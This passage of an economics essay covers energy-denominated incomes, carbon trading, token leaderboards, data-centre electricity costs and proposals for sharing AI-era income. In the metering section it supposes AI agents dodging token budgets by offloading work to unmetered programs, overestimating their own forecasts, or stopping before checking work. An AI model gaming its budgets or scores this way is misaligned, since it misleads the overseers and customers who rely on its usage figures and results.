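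Only 47 people answered the final survey. Of these, 36% (about 17 people) said they now travelled in a less polluting way, and that information about their own emissions was a more important reason than the prizes. However, 21% (about 10 people) admitted to cheating by switching off the phone's positioning, leaving the phone at home, or recording car journeys as something else.

The organisers filled in missing data with average daily emissions. This kept the market in balance but still rewarded some cheats. If the average was about 3 kg a day, someone planning a 100 km drive that would emit 15 kg could switch off the phone and save 12 kg of allowance.

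The Lahti trial showed that a phone can run a personal carbon trading scheme, and Turner considers the policy viable after it. But the participants were volunteers, more than a third of them had no car, and nobody had to pay for going over the limit, so the trial hardly tested how people behave when an allowance restricts them. The cheating is more informative, because people did it for prizes worth a few euros. Fleming's design would have prevented it by collecting units at the pump, where leaving a phone at home makes no difference.

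### Bitcoin pays for computation

Bitcoin lets people earn money by using energy. Its miners run machines that make a huge number of guesses to find a value that meets a certain condition. About every ten minutes, one miner succeeds, adds a block of payments to the shared record and receives new coins, 3.125 per block since April 2024. If miners add machines and the blocks come too quickly, the software makes the condition harder to meet.

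Miners are rewarded for guesses, not for the electricity they use, so each miner wants efficient machines. But efficiency doesn't reduce total electricity use. If every machine becomes twice as efficient, miners can afford to run twice as many, the condition a guess must meet becomes harder, and electricity use returns to about where it was. Miners' potential earnings limit how much electricity they use. At $80,000 a coin, the new coins are worth about $13 billion a year. If miners spend 60% of that on electricity at 5 cents per kWh, they use about 160 billion kWh, a third of what all the world's data centres used in 2025.

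Defenders of mining reply that the spending keeps the network secure. Anyone who wanted to reverse old payments would need more computing power than all the honest miners together, so an attack costs more when miners spend more. That is correct, but how much miners spend depends on the price of the coin, not on how much security users need. Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, switched in 2022 to a system in which people who check payments put up a deposit and lose it if they cheat, and its electricity use fell by more than 99%. Bitcoin's supporters object that deposits give power to those who already own coins, whereas anyone with a machine and a power supply can mine.

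### Companies that scored staff by tokens

In 2025 and 2026 some large companies ranked employees by how many model tokens they used, a practice called tokenmaxxing. According to Munis (2026), a Meta employee set up an unofficial leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that gave the top 250 users titles such as "Token Legend". Staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of about 700 million for each of the company's 85,000 employees. The Decoder reports that some left AI agents running for hours to raise their totals.

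Amazon had a leaderboard too, and the Financial Times reported that employees ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb it (cited in Roytburg, 2026, *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*). Amazon had told them that token counts wouldn't affect performance reviews, but several suspected that managers were watching the counts anyway. The company later dropped the leaderboard. A senior vice-president told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI" (quoted in Rogelberg, 2026, *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards*).

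These accounts rely heavily on unnamed employees, and nobody has published how much of the usage was waste. High use can be worthwhile. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, said his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive as a result. DORA, a research programme on software development, sees one real benefit in leaderboards, that they get hesitant developers to try the tools. That is a reason to run a leaderboard for a few weeks, but once everyone has tried the tools, the ranking mostly rewards using them more than the work requires.

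The bills ended the fashion for tokenmaxxing. Uber spent its 2026 AI budget in four months and then limited each employee to $1,500 a month. By June, AT&T, Meta and Walmart were also limiting use, according to *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026). A consultant at Bain told the Associated Press that her clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month, partly because staff used the most powerful models even to write emails (ABC News, *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades*, 2026). Some companies now send easy questions to cheaper models automatically.

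If the $1,500 doesn't carry over, an employee with $600 left on the 30th has the same incentive to spend it as a citizen under technocracy with 5,000 kWh left. An employee who has used up the limit may switch to a private account, which costs the employer nothing but may expose its data.

### Getting work off the meter

AI agents with energy or token budgets would have similar options. An agent short of tokens could write a small program and leave it running on an ordinary processor. If the processor draws 200 watts for ten hours, it uses 2 kWh, about as much as a model uses to write four million tokens, but the agent's token count hardly changes. The program is sometimes the better method, but the agent would choose it even when it wasn't.

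People have long evaded fuel rules by diverting fuel. In 1948, when private motorists were still short of petrol, the British government dyed petrol for commercial vehicles red so that police could detect it in private cars. Computing is much easier to divert than petrol. If one country taxed the energy that AI uses, a company could send the job to a data centre in another country within a second, and a tariff on imported answers would be harder to collect than one on physical goods such as chairs.

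Sellers can also misreport usage. A model's vocabulary usually allows several ways to divide the same text into tokens, so a company could bill one word as three, and the customer, who sees only the word, couldn't tell. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows that payment per token gives sellers a reason to overcount. Even a seller that has to disclose how its model generates text could overcharge significantly without arousing suspicion. The paper proposes charging per character, which any customer can count. This removes the motive for false counts, although a seller could still earn more by making the answers longer.

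Budgets based on forecasts encourage another kind of misstatement. An agent that scores higher for finishing under its own energy estimate has a reason to overestimate. If it scores higher for using few tokens, it may stop before checking its work.

Automatic meters would solve many of the older problems. Nobody can forge a coupon or bribe a clerk if a sealed meter records the electricity entering a building, and planners would have the figures at once. But a data centre with its own gas turbines could draw little electricity from the grid while burning a great deal of fuel, so officials would have to meter the gas as well.

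Measuring the energy used for a job can't show whether the result was worth that energy. Suppose a programming job is worth $200 if it succeeds, and an agent has an 80% chance of success. Spending another $5 on computing would raise the chance to 90%, a gain of $20 on average. A further $5 would raise it only to 91%, a gain of $2. The agent should spend the first $5 but not the second. It would spend neither if it were scored on saving energy, and both if it were rewarded for using more tokens.

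A seller that pays for its own computing and earns a fee only when the job succeeds has a reason to stop computing at about the right point. But it also has a reason to count doubtful jobs as successes, so the customer still has to check the work.

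## Who would receive the energy income

Two countries could use the same energy unit and the same prices but divide their income very differently. In the economy of robots and meals, a meal costs 17.5 kWh regardless of who receives the income. Suppose that economy has 1,000 people and 17,500 kWh a day. If an authority gives everyone an equal share, as the technocrats proposed, each person gets 17.5 kWh a day, enough to buy one meal. If ten people own the power stations, they receive all 17,500 kWh, and the other 990 eat only if the owners hire them or give them something.

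Which owners gain depends on what is scarce. When buyers pay an extra 50 kWh for the chip in each robot, a meal costs 23.75 kWh, of which 6.25 kWh goes to chip owners. When the robots' financiers expect a 50% return, a meal costs 26.4 kWh, of which they receive 8.9 kWh.

### Why the technocrats separated income from work

The technocrats presented equal shares as an engineering requirement. Technocracy Inc. argued that hourly pay had distributed output tolerably well as long as producing more took more hours of labour. Then fuel-driven machines took over, and in the two decades before 1934 output rose while hours fell. The group predicted that wages tied to hours would buy less and less of what the factories made, and that the unsold goods would bring production to a halt.

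Suppose ten workers make 100 pairs of shoes a day and earn enough to buy all of them. A new machine lets two workers make 200 pairs. If a day's pay still buys ten pairs, the two workers can buy only 20 of the 200. The technocrats expected the other 180 to go unsold, but the owners could spend their profits on something else, and pay could rise, as it generally did. The United States had about 48 million people employed in 1929 and has more than 160 million now, and employees' pay still makes up about 60% of national income.

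The argument also doesn't lead to equal shares by itself. If wages stop working as a way to distribute goods, all the output could go to the owners of the machines. The technocrats' plan avoided this only by abolishing private industry.

### Wages and ownership when AI can do most work

Economists now study the case the technocrats thought they were living through, in which machines replace human labour. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) treat production as a combination of physical capital, including chips and robots, and instructions that people or AI supply. In their model, as long as some essential tasks need people, those people are scarce and well paid, and labour keeps a substantial share of income in the long run. Once AI can do every essential task, labour's share falls towards zero.

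The share going to AI software also falls towards zero. Software can be copied onto any suitable machine, so the machines become the scarce input and their owners collect nearly all the income. This assumes that each input earns roughly what it contributes, but a company with a model that nobody could match might keep charging a high price for it.

For work that AI can do completely, the cost of running the AI limits wages. If a day of office work takes an AI 1 kWh, and electricity is 7% of the cost of running it, the total cost is about $1.20. No employer would pay a person much more than that for the same work, although AI companies may charge more than their costs, which would raise the limit. Growiec and colleagues note that manual workers could keep their wages for longer, because robots may remain scarce after office software is plentiful.

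Ownership is much less equal than the ability to work, since each person has one brain but can own any number of chips. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, American income before redistribution scores 0.42, wealth 0.75 and shareholdings more than 0.9.

Owners of energy would not necessarily do best. Natural resources of all kinds earn less than 5% of income, and that share has been fairly flat, though it would rise if energy became the input that limits production.

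### Household electricity bills

Power station owners are already gaining from AI in one part of the United States. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, holds auctions that set the price it pays power stations for being available at peak times. Old stations receive the same price as new ones. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024-25 to $329 for 2026-27, according to *Data centers and your electric bills* (Sherman, 2026).

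Monitoring Analytics, the company that monitors this market, attributes $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the charges from the last four auctions to data centres (*Market Monitor Report*, 2026). That is about $440 for each of the 67 million people PJM serves, though businesses and the data centres themselves pay part of it. Most of the money goes to the owners of existing power stations. Much of the demand does not exist yet. Utility Dive reports that $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion the monitor attributed to data centres in the December 2025 auction was for centres that nobody had built. If the forecasts are too high, customers will have paid for capacity they didn't need.

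In the first half of 2026, these charges raised PJM's wholesale cost of power by about 11%, or 1.1 cents per kWh. A household that uses 900 kWh a month would pay about $10 more if its supplier passed on the full amount. But wholesale costs rose 50% in a year, and most of that increase came from the price of energy itself, which spiked in January. The monitor's estimate excludes any effect of data centres on that price.

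Sherman, writing for an Illinois consumer group, blames capacity prices for most of a 29 to 50% rise in household supply costs there. That seems a little too strong. If capacity is now a fifth of the supply cost, as Sherman says, an elevenfold rise in its price would have raised that cost by about 22%.

Using national data up to 2024, however, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimate that data centres lowered residential electricity prices, by about 0.4% for every 10% increase in a state's data centre capacity. Data centre companies may choose states where they expect cheap power, which would produce a misleading correlation, so the economists used the miles of interstate highway planned for each state in 1947 to predict where the centres would go. This method works only if those plans have no other connection with later electricity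 prices, which is hard to check. Two of the three authors work at EPRI, a research institute that electricity companies help to fund.

Both findings can be right. Most of a grid's costs are fixed, so when it has spare capacity, a large new customer helps pay for wires and power stations that everyone uses. When capacity is short, the new customer bids up the price for everyone. Watten and colleagues warn that supply constraints could reverse their result, and PJM appears to have reached that point.

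Data centres may also raise household electricity costs in Texas. In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) modelled 371 announced projects and found that they could add 1.64 cents per kWh to residential costs. About two-thirds of the increase came from wholesale prices and the rest from transmission charges. When the model allowed new gas-fired power stations near the data centres, the increase fell to 0.92 cents.

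### Proposals for sharing the proceeds

People who expect AI to replace most work have suggested several ways to share the income. They differ in what people would receive and who would pay:

| Proposal | What each person receives | Who pays | What the recipient can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy certificate | An equal energy income | Nobody directly, since the authority owns all industry | Buy personal goods within two years |
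| Universal high income | Dollars from the Treasury | Unspecified | Spend, save or give it away |
| Universal basic compute | A slice of computing capacity | Unspecified | Use, resell or donate it |
| Public stake in AI companies | Dividends, if the government passes them on | Shareholders, or taxpayers if the government buys the shares | Spend the dividends |
| Tax on compute or energy | An equal payment in dollars | Data centre owners, and probably their customers | Spend, save or give it away |

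Elon Musk calls energy the true currency, but the income he proposes would be paid in dollars. In April 2026 he wrote that a "universal high income", paid in federal cheques, was the best answer to unemployment caused by AI (Colliander, 2026, *Musks radikala AI-plan får stöd av kryptoförespråkare*). He has argued that this wouldn't cause inflation, because AI and robots would increase the supply of goods faster than the money supply grew. He gave no funding mechanism or timetable, according to *Elon Musk proposes direct Treasury payments to Americans in AI-driven economy* (Mullick, 2026).

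Musk is right that a government can create more money without raising prices if output grows, but the rate of growth limits the amount. Americans hold about $23 trillion in cash and bank deposits. If output and the money supply both grew by 2.5% a year, the new money would come to about $2,000 a year for each adult. At 20% growth, it would come to about $17,000 each, or a seventh of national income in total. A high income would therefore require even faster growth or taxes on the people who own the robots.

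Sam Altman suggested in 2024 that everybody might instead get "a slice of GPT-7's compute", which they could use, resell or donate to cancer research. He never went into further detail, according to TechSpot. AI data centres had a capacity of about 30 GW at the end of 2025, or 3.7 watts for each person in the world. That would run an H100 chip for about five minutes a day. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that time would be worth about $64 a year.

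Most people would probably sell their share of computing, which would turn universal basic compute into a cash payment that moved with the price of chip time. Its one real advantage over cash is that, if AI does most of the work, people with their own computing could put an AI to work for themselves and wouldn't depend entirely on what its owners chose to sell. A fixed share of the world's computing would also keep its value better than a fixed number of chip-hours, because it would provide more computing as companies built more.

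By April 2026 Altman believed less in basic income and preferred "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else", as the commentator Weeks quotes him. Senator Bernie Sanders wants every major AI lab to put half its stock into a national fund. Stanford, in *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies' Riches*, complains that such plans leave the shares with the government and don't explain how citizens would receive any money. A fund would also need to be very large to pay people much. One that held $1 trillion of shares and paid out 4% a year would give each American about $120 a year.

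Alaska invests part of its oil revenue in a public fund that has paid nearly every resident an equal dividend since 1982, most recently $1,000 in 2025. Residents have no shares to sell, unlike Russians in 1992, when the government gave every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many people quickly sold their vouchers for very little, and a small group ended up owning much of the country's industry. Growiec and colleagues favour giving everyone a stake in capital, but only if people can't sell it or accumulate more.

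Taxes redistribute the income without changing ownership. Korinek and Lockwood argue in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026) that the right tax depends on who uses the output, and that governments should mainly tax consumption, including AI services sold to households, while people still consume most of that output. A constant 25% consumption tax has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages and on the wealth people already hold, so it reaches the rich even after wages have dwindled. Taxing the chips that businesses use would discourage companies from building them.

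Consumption taxes stop working if autonomous AI systems use most of the output themselves, for example to build more chips. In that case, Korinek and Lockwood propose taxing the systems' capital each year. In their simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. If the capital grew by 10% a year before tax, people would receive 4% and the capital would still grow by 6%.

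Growiec and colleagues have more confidence in taxing capital, because they expect nearly all the income to go to capital. They expect a tax on model tokens to lose its effect as the income from software shrinks. The disagreement is largely about how much investment a tax on capital would discourage or drive abroad. They describe one proposal that would reduce evasion by making companies buy permits before building robots or chips, and pay the proceeds to citizens.

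An energy tax is easier to collect, since data centres already have meters, but it wouldn't raise much. A tax of 10 cents per kWh on all the electricity data centres used in 2025 would bring in about $48 billion, or $6 for each person in the world. It would more than double a typical site's electricity bill but raise its total costs by only about 8%. Taxing only the energy would miss most of the income, which goes to the owners of the chips.

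### What an equal share of energy would be today

The world as a whole could not afford to give every adult the technocrats' 116 kWh a day. These are round figures for a population of 8.2 billion:

| | Total per year | Per person per day |
|---|---|---|
| World electricity | 31,000 TWh | 10 kWh |
| All energy the world uses, including fuel burned in power stations | 180,000 TWh | 60 kWh |

The technocrats would have given the full income only to people over 25, of whom there are now about 4.9 billion. Giving each of them 116 kWh a day would take about 15% more energy than the whole world uses, leaving nothing for children, hospitals or new power stations. If two-fifths of the world's energy went to personal incomes, roughly the share the example would have required in North America in 1930, each adult over 25 would get about 40 kWh a day.

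Total energy use in the United States is about 220 kWh per person per day, so dividing the world's energy equally would cut Americans' use by almost three-quarters. The technocrats never had to address this problem, because their plan covered only North America.

However, people can do much more with a kWh today than they could in 1934. An electric car that uses 0.3 kWh a mile can go 34 miles on the 10 kWh of electricity in the table, about two-thirds as far as the technocrats' Ford would have gone on the full 116 kWh.

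### Equal energy and unequal lives

People with the same energy income would still live differently. Suppose it takes 23,000 kWh a year to heat a house in Minneapolis and 7,000 in San Diego. The technocrats' income comes to about 42,400 kWh a year. Someone living alone would spend 54% of it on heating in Minneapolis and 17% in San Diego. A couple in Minneapolis would spend 27% of their joint income, because they would have two incomes and one house to heat.

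Illness and disability also affect how much energy a person needs. A home oxygen machine that draws 350 watts around the clock uses 8.4 kWh a day. That is 7% of the income the technocrats proposed, but most of an equal share of the world's electricity. The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1979 that a disabled person may need more than others to live equally well. An authority could add an allowance for cold weather or medical equipment, but it would then have to decide what each person needs. The technocrats had chosen equal incomes partly to keep the records simple.

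Some of the most important things people buy take very little energy to provide. If the accounts leave out what workers consume, an hour of a nurse's time costs almost nothing in kWh. Everyone could then easily afford round-the-clock care, but there wouldn't be enough nurses to provide it. If nurses set their own prices, someone who needed one all day could run out of energy income within a week, while a healthy neighbour with the same income lived comfortably.

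### Control of the budget and the records

Under technocracy, a citizen's income would depend on two numbers chosen by the board: the total energy budget and the amount deducted before incomes were distributed. If deductions rose from 60% to 70% of the budget, every income would fall by a quarter. Most board members would run an industry or public service that benefited from larger deductions, and citizens could not vote them out.

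Technocracy Inc. openly dismissed democracy and "philosophic concepts of human equality" as useless for designing an industrial system, and listed among its aims a standard of living that could be "arbitrarily set as an independent variable". The chief executive would serve until retirement, and only a two-thirds vote of the board could overrule or remove him. He would also command the armed forces and a single continental police force.

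The board could not have determined by experiment whether people would rather have more hospitals or more travel. Elected governments also change people's payments. Alaska's governor cut the oil dividend roughly in half in 2016, but Alaskans could vote against him, and he left office two years later.

The record of purchases would have given the authorities another kind of power, because an official can often infer an illness, a pregnancy, a religion or attendance at a political meeting from what someone buys, and where and when. In the 1930s, clerks with punched-card machines could have added up the totals but could hardly have watched everybody, whereas AI could. If 340 million Americans each made five purchases a day, and each record took 100 tokens, a model would have to read 170 billion tokens daily. At 390 Wh per million tokens, that would take about 66,000 kWh. If electricity is again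 7% of the cost, reading the records would cost about $80,000 a day.

Banks and shops already hold much of this information, but it is divided among many companies, and people can still pay in cash. Governments can still use bank accounts against protesters, as Canada did in 2022 when it had banks freeze more than 200 accounts connected with a truckers' blockade without first going to court. Under technocracy, a person whose certificates stopped working would have had no cash and no other employer or shop to turn to.

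To keep production in line with demand, the planners needed only the number of shoes sold in each region, not the buyers' names. They needed names to stop people from transferring their income. Anonymous coupons protect privacy but are easy to sell, so a society that wanted both privacy and equal shares would probably have to accept some trading.

### Whether AI agents could hold entitlements

An agent that spends its owner's budget doesn't need an income of its own. An AI that keeps what it earns is a harder case. Growiec and colleagues suggest that AI systems could keep their earnings if lawmakers gave them legal personhood, or if they operated through people acting as fronts.

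Equal shares of an energy income don't work if AI agents receive them too, because agents can be copied. If every American and every agent received the same share, and companies ran a billion agents, people would receive only about a quarter of the total. Anyone who controlled agents could claim more by starting more copies. A fixed allowance for each company would prevent this, but the allowance would go to the company's owners. The income would therefore have to go to human beings, and agents could spend it only on their behalf.

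If AI systems owned chips and power stations, they would collect the energy income as owners and wouldn't need an allowance. Growiec and colleagues describe an economy in which such systems reinvest what they earn and own a growing share of all capital. Inequality among people could fall, because the people who used to own the machines would lose the most. People and AI systems might then compete for energy and land, and dividing what was left to people equally could still leave everyone poor.
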